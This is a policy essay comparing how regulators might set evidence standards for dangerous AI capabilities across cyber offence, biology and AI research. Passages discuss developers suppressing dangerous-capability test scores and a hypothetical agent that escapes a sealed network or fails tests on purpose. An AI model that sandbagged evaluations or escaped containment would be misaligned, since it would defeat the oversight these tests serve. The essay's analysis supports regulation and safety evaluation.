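The argument first assumes that developers know what they are submitting, but many test because they don't know. A developer that thinks its model is probably safe will apply whatever the limit is, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, the harm again depends on the domain. Tetenov shows that tests of this kind still give the best guarantee when applicants are unsure, if the data are normally distributed. But that guarantee concerns the worst mix of applicants. A regulator who expects mostly honest mistakes has good reason to demand stronger evidence in biology. This doesn't weaken the deterrent, because C / R is only an upper limit on the error she can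 allow.

The extension also assumes a single decision about whether to release the model. Developers more often release it with restrictions in one domain, such as filters on biology questions. The gain from passing the biology test is then only the sales the filters would have cost. As an invented example, suppose restrictions would cost $50 million in sales in biology and $1 billion in cyber offence, where they also block ordinary programming. If the tests cost $5 million in each domain, the limits are 10% in biology and 0.5% in cyber offence. The standards differ again, and biology's is laxer because the formula ranks domains by sales instead of harm.

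Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, study separate approvals of this kind, such as approving one drug for several groups of patients. The more findings a company can test, the more chances it has to pass one by luck, so the limit for each should tighten unless the cost of testing rises in proportion. Using clinical trial cost data, they calculate that a 5% limit for one finding should become 3.2% for each of two, 2.6% for each of three, and 1.4% for a very large number. These figures fit a model in which each extra finding adds 28% of the cost of the first. AI tests in different domains also share costs, as audits do. But the formula assumes that the findings are equally important, so it can't show that biology and manipulation should have the same limit.

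Finally, the reasoning requires data that the applicant can't distort. SecureBio notes that a developer could hold down a model's score on a test for a dangerous capability while the capability keeps growing. If developers can do this, dangerous models will pass at a rate far above α, and a stricter standard won't deter developers from submitting them.

Later research has relaxed other assumptions. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* by Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), the regulator balances false positives against false negatives while anticipating which companies will apply. The choice of threshold then depends again on the costs of the errors, which restores the reason for different thresholds. According to *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), other extensions cover cautious applicants, several competing applicants and a regulator who pays part of the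 cost of the experiments.

### Expected harm in cyber offence

Even if confidence has to differ between domains, regulators could still hold them all to one measure by limiting expected harm. They would then need to estimate it in each domain. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to do this, mainly in order to compare companies. For each route by which people misuse a model, they multiply three quantities:

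expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The harm a model adds is the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it. For example, they assume that without AI there are 80 million phishing attempts a year to steal passwords, that 10% succeed, and that each success causes a $10,000 loss, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the new ones succeed, which adds $19.2 billion.

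The calculation assumes that existing attackers get no benefit from the model. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the added harm on this route would be $35.2 billion.

With ten such routes, the total is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public interface. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this total for other ways of releasing the model and for uncertainty in global cybercrime costs.

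| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's files to download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

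They compare these totals with the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws. Only the totals for release to approved customers and for use inside the company fall below it. They say the comparison is loose because the laws concern a single event, while the totals add up a year of mostly small crimes.

All the inputs to the added harm are their own estimates, which they present as illustrations. They chose the figures for the ten routes so that the baseline would sum to $500 billion. They give no source for the assumption that checks on customers remove almost all the harm. If about three times as much harm got through as they assume, the added harm from release to approved customers would also exceed $1 billion. They also have two estimates, 60% and 8.4%, for the probability that an expert-level intrusion succeeds, which is an important step, and they don't resolve the difference.

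They also set the benefit to defenders at zero. Common crimes such as phishing account for $49.65 billion, most of the total, and this is where they think defenders already use AI most. If defensive use offset three quarters of that amount, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

None of this changes the result for public release, which stays far above $1 billion. But by their figures, an older model that could never complete an expert intrusion would still add $49.9 billion a year, so a $1 billion limit would have caught models that nobody regarded as dangerous.

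Anterola and colleagues set their minimum threshold for cyber offence without using the dollar figure. A model crosses it if it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network at least once, within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed.

To avoid relying on one lucky run, the threshold counts as crossed only if the lower end of a statistical interval for the success rate is above zero. But the specified interval excludes zero after a single success, however many attempts there were, so one lucky run is still enough. Ten failures in ten attempts count as below the threshold, though they rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. The result also depends on the computing budget, because the success rate keeps rising as the model gets more computing time.

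### Why biology has no threshold yet

In biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't calculate a final figure. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage to get the overall probability. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at planning and a 5% chance at each of three physical stages, ignoring the other two stages. The overall chance is one in 16,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only raise it to one in 8,000.

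The product can also understate the risk. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a physical stage, each with a 5% chance, the chance of completing it is almost 10%. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening the physical barriers.

The calculation fails for lack of data. Researchers can check each term for cyber offence against recorded attacks or simulated networks, but in biology attempts are close to zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the harm is hypothetical. No existing test combines coverage of the whole chain, validation by several parties and room for models to improve. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the company's signal threshold of 2. Graders then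 judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anthropic published no uncertainty intervals, so the differences between models could be noise.

Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a future threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. A model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, it more than doubled the chance of success, for example, with the help concentrated at the physical stages.

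The best direct evidence about those stages is a laboratory trial with 153 participants, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). SecureBio considers it the only uplift study so far that is large enough. Novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the construction of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

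In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. By the usual approximation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

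Other results leaned towards a benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If that last estimate has roughly a log-normal distribution, the chance that these models at least doubled success was about 13%. If, as a simplification, we count doubling success on such tasks as dangerous, a regulator with a cost ratio of 99:1 would restrict the models, and one with a ratio of 3:1 would not. The 90th percentile is slightly above 2, so models from 2025 might have crossed the threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketch, although the trial measured typical laboratory tasks and not a complete attack. A reader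 of only the main result would have concluded that AI made no difference.

### Another measure for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues drop expected harm and instead measure how fast a company's models improve on a composite benchmark index, relative to the trend in a fixed earlier period. The threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months. OpenAI's definition refers to a fivefold speed-up for several months and Anthropic's to a doubling over a year. If "several" means three, both definitions add the same amount of progress. A fivefold speed-up adds four years' worth of progress per year, or one year's worth in three months, and a doubling adds one year's worth over a full year.

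They tested this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the previous trend of 16.4. This is below the threshold, although the calculation relies on scores read from a chart.

A rate of progress can't be added to dollars or casualties. The three domains end up with different units and different standards of evidence.

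| Domain | Unit | What crosses the threshold | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Dollars a year, but not used for the threshold | Completing a 32-step simulated attack | One observed success |
| Biology (proposed) | Casualties | For example, doubling the chance of a successful attack | About one chance in ten that it does |
| AI research | Points on a benchmark index per year | Five times the earlier trend for three months | The central estimate, with no allowance for error |

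The approach in cyber offence is a "ruling in" policy, while the proposal for biology is close to "ruling out". This difference between domains doesn't count against Anterola and colleagues' aim, which is to make thresholds uniform across companies. But it does suggest that a common measure of harm isn't feasible for now. That weakens the case for tolerating the same amount of harm in every domain, but it also means advocates of domain-specific standards lack the figures to calculate theirs. They can still use the ranking of costs to justify a stricter standard in biology, but not to say how much stricter it should be.

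### One standard for every federal agency

The United States government once considered a single standard for judging very different risks. In January 2006 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published a draft bulletin with "uniform, minimum standards" for all federal risk assessments. It contained seven general standards and nine special ones for influential assessments. OMB and several agencies then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review it.

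The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) records that the committee at first expected to suggest changes, but unanimously agreed that the bulletin was fundamentally flawed and recommended that OMB withdraw it. The committee noted that exposure to a chemical, a malfunction at a nuclear power plant and the collapse of a dam raise different technical questions, and concluded that "one size does not fit all".

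Some of the committee's specific complaints apply to AI. The bulletin required a central estimate of each risk, which the committee thought could mislead when some people are much more sensitive than others. It also prescribed one way of evaluating uncertainty, although scientists had not agreed on one, and the committee feared that agencies would produce ranges of meaningless numbers. An AI developer that had to attach "95% confidence" to a manipulation study could easily produce meaningless numbers too. The bulletin used phrases such as "where appropriate" to allow for differences between fields, much as the EU Code does with its "appropriate" safety margins, but the committee didn't think this showed enough understanding of those fields.

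The committee also objected that OMB had not shown how well agencies were already doing or what the change would cost and achieve. The case for a uniform standard in AI has the same gap, because nobody has measured how much regulators would gain from it.

The precedent has limits. OMB's proposal covered how to estimate and report a risk, not how sure an agency must be before acting on it, so the committee's advice counts most directly against uniform methods and reports. The EU Code already largely applies these to its four risks, though in more general terms than OMB's. The committee also supported consistency as a goal. It recommended that OMB state general principles and leave the technical guidance to the agencies, and it strongly urged agencies that deal with similar hazards to write that guidance together.

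## Arrangements between one standard and many

The National Research Council recommended one compromise between a single standard and several, in which agencies agree on principles and each works out its own technical detail. AI regulators could choose a more specific arrangement, such as a common scale for grading evidence, a common minimum, a default that developers may depart from, a rule for findings that fit two domains, or an outside body that chooses the domain.

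A hypothetical case shows how these arrangements differ. A developer has built an agent that can work for hours on a computer network, find flaws and move from machine to machine. These skills matter for cyber offence, because a criminal could direct them, and for loss of control, because the agent could use them against its operators. The developer runs the agent 40 times in a sealed test network, and it never escapes. If a 5% escape rate counts as dangerous, 40 runs without an escape rule it out with only 87% confidence.

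Suppose that a dangerous agent escapes in exactly 5% of honest attempts and a safe one never does. If the chance of danger in cyber offence was 50% before the tests, the 40 failures reduce it to 11%. In loss of control, suppose that the chance was 20% before the tests, but that one dangerous agent in five would fail them on purpose. The same failures then reduce the chance to 7%. Suppose also that the action threshold is 25% in cyber offence (a cost ratio of 3:1) and 10% in loss of control (9:1).

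### A common scale with separate thresholds

Developers could grade their evidence on one scale in every domain, while regulators set a separate action threshold for each. Many organisations that write clinical guidelines use a scale of this kind, called GRADE. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome of a treatment, such as death or pain, as high, moderate, low or very low.

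Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, contradict each other, address a slightly different question, are too small, or probably leave out unpublished results. They can raise it, for example if the effect is very large. A panel decides only after this whether to recommend the treatment strongly or weakly, and it also considers harms, costs and what patients want. *GUIDE* (2026) describes an AI system for writing guidelines that also rates the evidence before drafting a recommendation.

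GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, so a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. GRADE's guidance gives the example of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. The evidence that vitamin K or plasma limits the bleeding is of low certainty, but the patient may die without treatment, so the panel strongly recommends it. A regulator could likewise restrict a model over biological risks on low-certainty evidence, and require more certain evidence before restricting one over manipulation, without overstating the evidence in either domain.

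The reasons for lowering a rating apply well to AI. Leaked answers bias a test, a multiple-choice exam addresses a different question from laboratory work, and 20 runs are too few. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would start with a high rating because it was randomised. It would lose a level for its wide interval and probably another if the question concerned a 2026 model, because the participants used 2025 models.

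One danger is that every claim gets a low rating. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of how AI systems divide work among their parts, adapted GRADE to machine learning benchmarks and rated all its claims that one approach performs better than another low or very low. If verdicts on dangerous capabilities were all rated that low, the grades wouldn't help an official choose which to look into.

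A grade also doesn't give the probability that the cost rule requires. *AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, scores how good a safeguard is separately from how strong the evidence for it is. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described gets the top score, 3, but an evidence level of E1, near the bottom of the scale. The evidence levels only rank checks by strength, so regulators who used such a scale would still have to convert a grade like "moderate" into a number, and they might do so differently in each domain.

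GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes a scale for safeguards instead of capabilities. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how easily people can bypass them, what the model can do once they are bypassed, and how often the filters block harmless prompts. They would report separately on each way they offer the model, since the same model may have weaker protection on another platform. Evaluators could then combine filters, access controls and monitoring into "safeguard levels" and judge whether a level is adequate against a given kind of attacker, since one that stops a novice might not stop a state laboratory.

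This is a common scale with separate thresholds inside one domain. It could plausibly extend to cyber offence, where companies use the same kinds of filters and account checks. It would extend less well to loss of control, because checking customers doesn't help when the model itself is the threat. The figures on blocked harmless prompts would be useful in any domain, since they measure part of the harm from false positives, on which there is little data. The combined level is riskier, because a developer with excellent filters and poor account checks might receive a middling level, and attackers would exploit the weak account checks.

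In the invented case, the evidence might be rated moderate for cyber offence, because 40 runs is a small sample, and low for loss of control, because the agent may also have held back. The 11% is below the cyber threshold of 25% and the 7% is below the loss-of-control threshold of 10%, so the developer may release the agent without restrictions. An official who saw the low grade would at least know to be wary of the 7%.

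That release is a mistake under the cost rule, but it is easy to miss because the decision for each domain is right when considered alone. A threshold of 25% means that the harm from a dangerous agent would be four times the value of the legitimate use that a restriction would prevent, and a threshold of 10% means ten times. One restriction prevents both harms and gives up the legitimate use only once. If the harms don't overlap, the expected harm is 0.11 × 4 + 0.07 × 10 = 1.14 times the value of that use, so restricting the agent is slightly better. A developer would find this only by judging the overall risk, as the EU Code requires.

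### A common minimum

Regulators could instead require the same minimum standard in every domain and let any developer or domain exceed it. Anterola and colleagues use "harmonization" for a minimum of this kind, though they mainly want it to apply across companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports an emerging consensus, limited to biology, on a core threshold past which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

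California may go further. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state report of 16 November 2026 proposes baseline safety, security and transparency requirements that large developers would have to meet throughout a model's development. Licensed verifiers would turn the requirements into test procedures. The legislature would have to approve the proposal.

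A minimum standard adds no loss in domains that already need a stricter one. In the earlier example with three models, the correct thresholds gave a total expected loss of 1.70. A minimum standard that required restriction above a 50% chance of danger would change nothing. One that required it above 25% would also restrict the manipulation model, which has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the loss would rise to 2.10.

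Neither minimum would stop the developer from presenting the biology model as a cyber case, because the model's 5% chance of danger is below both limits. A limit below 5% would catch it, but the developer would then have to restrict all three models, with the same loss of 2.50 as under a strict uniform standard. A minimum therefore prevents reclassification only to the extent that it approaches the strictest standard.

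Suppose the minimum for the agent is 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 5%. This takes 59 clean runs, so the developer has to do 19 more automated runs. If the agent fails them all, the chance of danger falls to about 5% in cyber offence and 6% in loss of control. The expected harm is then about 0.75 times the value of the legitimate use, so release, which was doubtful before, becomes the right decision. More runs would do little for loss of control, since even an unlimited number of failures would leave a 4.8% chance that the agent is dangerous and failing on purpose.

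### A default that developers may depart from

Under a third arrangement, one standard applies in every domain unless the developer justifies a different one in advance. Scientists have long argued about whether to fix a standard or let researchers justify their own. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed lowering the default to 0.5% for claims of new discoveries and calling results between the two levels "suggestive".

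The main argument for lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% is arithmetical. If researchers test 110 ideas, of which 10 are true, about five of the 100 false ideas will pass at the 5% level. Even if all 10 true ideas pass, a third of the announced discoveries will be false. At the 0.5% level, about 5% will be false. When other researchers repeated published experiments in psychology, 50% of the results that had met the stricter level held up, compared with 24% of those that had met only the looser level.

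Benjamin and colleagues accepted that the right threshold depends on the cost of each error and on how likely the hypothesis was beforehand, and they did not propose changing the stricter rules in genetics and particle physics. Within the fields that share the 5% convention, however, they thought readers benefit from "a consistent benchmark", which is the legibility argument applied to similar fields. They stressed that their proposal was a standard of evidence, not a standard for policy action.

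Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that researchers should choose their own significance level (alpha), preferably by weighing costs and benefits, and justify it before they collect data. Other scientists could then review the choice. Lakens and colleagues noted that the difference in psychology had a *p*-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive under the proposal's own rule. They also argued that genetics is a poor example of a stricter field, because its tiny threshold only corrects for the huge number of tests and the overall error rate is still 5%. Fields with different thresholds can therefore have the same standard.

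At the stricter level, a study also needs about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, or 88% more if it tests for an effect in one direction only. Lakens and colleagues feared that researchers would repeat fewer studies and neglect people who are hard to recruit. The same problem would arise with AI tests, where ruling out a 5% success rate at 99.5% confidence takes 104 clean trials instead of 59.

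The dispute didn't end in agreement. De Ruiter (2018), in *Redefine or justify?*, found the objections unconvincing and backed the 0.5% level as the best remedy available for as long as psychologists keep using significance tests. Others wanted to drop statistical significance altogether, and in 2019 more than 800 researchers signed a comment in *Nature* calling for this. A task force of the American Statistical Association defended significance tests in 2021, but advised people who need a threshold for a decision to base it on the consequences of a wrong decision. In 2022 Maier and Lakens published practical methods for doing so, including one for choosing the level that minimises the combined harm from false positives and false negatives.

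The task force's advice suits AI better than the 0.5% default does, because a verdict on a model leads directly to a decision. But AI developers have more to gain from a lax standard than most scientists do, so the review matters more. It also matters when the standard is chosen. The developer in the invented case already has 87% confidence, so if it could choose its standard now, it could easily find reasons to justify 85%.

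Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers justify their assumptions to outside experts could supply the review. Tests that rest on unjustified assumptions would still be worth running, but nobody could use them to argue that a model is safe. Developers would also have to justify assumptions about future models, such as the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently do this rigorously.

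Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, suggests a milder arrangement, a public taxonomy of the decisions behind a safety claim. These include what the developer means by "safe", what it counts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Developers would disclose these decisions but could make them as they liked. Officials would understand the claims better but could not reject a poor reason.

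Suppose the default standard for the agent is 95%, and before testing the developer asked to use 85% in cyber offence because a needless restriction would take a tool away from defenders. If the reviewers agreed, the 87% is enough in that domain. In loss of control, the developer would have to justify the assumption that the agent didn't fail on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to do that, so the agent stays restricted, and 19 more runs wouldn't help.

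### The strictest standard for findings that fit two domains

A regulator could keep each domain's existing standard and add a rule for findings that are relevant to two domains. The developer would have to apply the lower of the two action thresholds in both domains and adopt the safeguards of both, so it would gain nothing by filing the finding under one domain instead of the other.

The 10% threshold applies to the agent in both domains. Its 11% chance of danger in cyber offence is too high, so the developer must restrict it. Adding the two harms also favours restriction, but the two methods agree partly by luck. If the chance in cyber offence had been 9%, the agent would have passed, although the expected harm would still have been 1.06 times the value of the legitimate use. Adding up the harms is more accurate than picking the stricter threshold, but it requires a common unit of harm,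 which biology and AI research don't yet have.

The hard part is deciding what counts as an overlap. An agent that can plan long tasks could also help run a laboratory, and if that makes its skills relevant to biology, the 1% threshold from the earlier example would apply to nearly every capable agent. The rule would then gradually become a strict uniform standard. Regulators could avoid this by listing the overlapping pairs in advance, starting with cyber offence and loss of control, or by requiring a threat model that links the finding to a specific harm in each domain. Developers would still argue that a finding is irrelevant to the stricter domain, but they would have to justify that claim to someone else.

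### An outside body that chooses the category

In the fifth arrangement, developers would submit their findings, and a regulator or another independent body would decide which domain's test applies.

The United States has taken a step towards such an arrangement in cyber offence. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to work with federal agencies on benchmarks that determine whether a model has advanced cyber capabilities and counts as a "covered frontier model" (Shein, *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily. The National Security Agency administers the benchmarks, which are classified (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), so outsiders can't check how officials sort the models.

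A panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California consider a related change for audits, in which state officials would assign evaluations to auditors and AI companies would no longer hire their own, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Like assigning the category, assigning the auditor takes a choice away from the party that benefits from it.

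An outside body needs staff, money and independence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and former officials said that the White House had recently asked its staff to report there informally. Critics fear political influence on its findings. A body under such pressure could misclassify a model as readily as a developer could.

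It also needs categories to choose from. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need for someone to define the harms and the acceptable risks as the first gap in British regulation.

An honest outside body would not change the result for the agent if it had to choose one category. The agent passes under cyber offence, at 11% against a limit of 25%, and under loss of control, at 7% against a limit of 10%. To change the result, the body would have to be able to assign both categories and add the harms. It would help more with comparing companies, because it would classify the same event the same way for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose frameworks attach heavier duties to different domains.

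### How the five compare

The table rates each arrangement on the three institutional aims and on the wrong decisions it leads to. The last column gives the result for the agent after 40 clean runs.

| Arrangement | Legibility | Resistance to reclassification | Comparable audits | Cost in errors | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale, separate thresholds | Good, unless most grades are low | Weak, because thresholds still differ | Good | None added if the probabilities are right; misfiling still possible | Released |
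| Common minimum | Partial: readers know the least that a verdict means | Weak, unless the minimum is nearly as strict as biology's standard | Partial | Small if the minimum is low; 0.40 in the three-model example at 25% | 19 more runs |
| Default with departures | Good if developers publish departures | Moderate: developers commit before seeing results | Partial: auditors check against the filed standard | Depends on the reviewers; blocks models where nobody can justify the assumptions | Restricted |
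| Strictest standard for overlaps | Little change | Strong for listed pairs, none elsewhere | Little change | Needless restrictions, but only on models that fit two domains | Restricted |
| Outside body | Partial: same categories for every company | Strong against relabelling, weak against reworded thresholds | Partial | The body's own mistakes and delays | Released |

The common scale helps regulators and auditors most, since an auditor could attach an assurance level to each grade, but it does not reduce the gain from misfiling. The overlap rule removes that gain where misfiling is easiest, between cyber offence and loss of control, and adds no burden in biology or manipulation as long as the list of pairs stays short. Regulators could adopt both without giving any two domains the same action threshold. They would still need someone other than the developer to decide when a finding fits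 a listed pair. A small body might be enough, because it would have only one question to answer about each finding.
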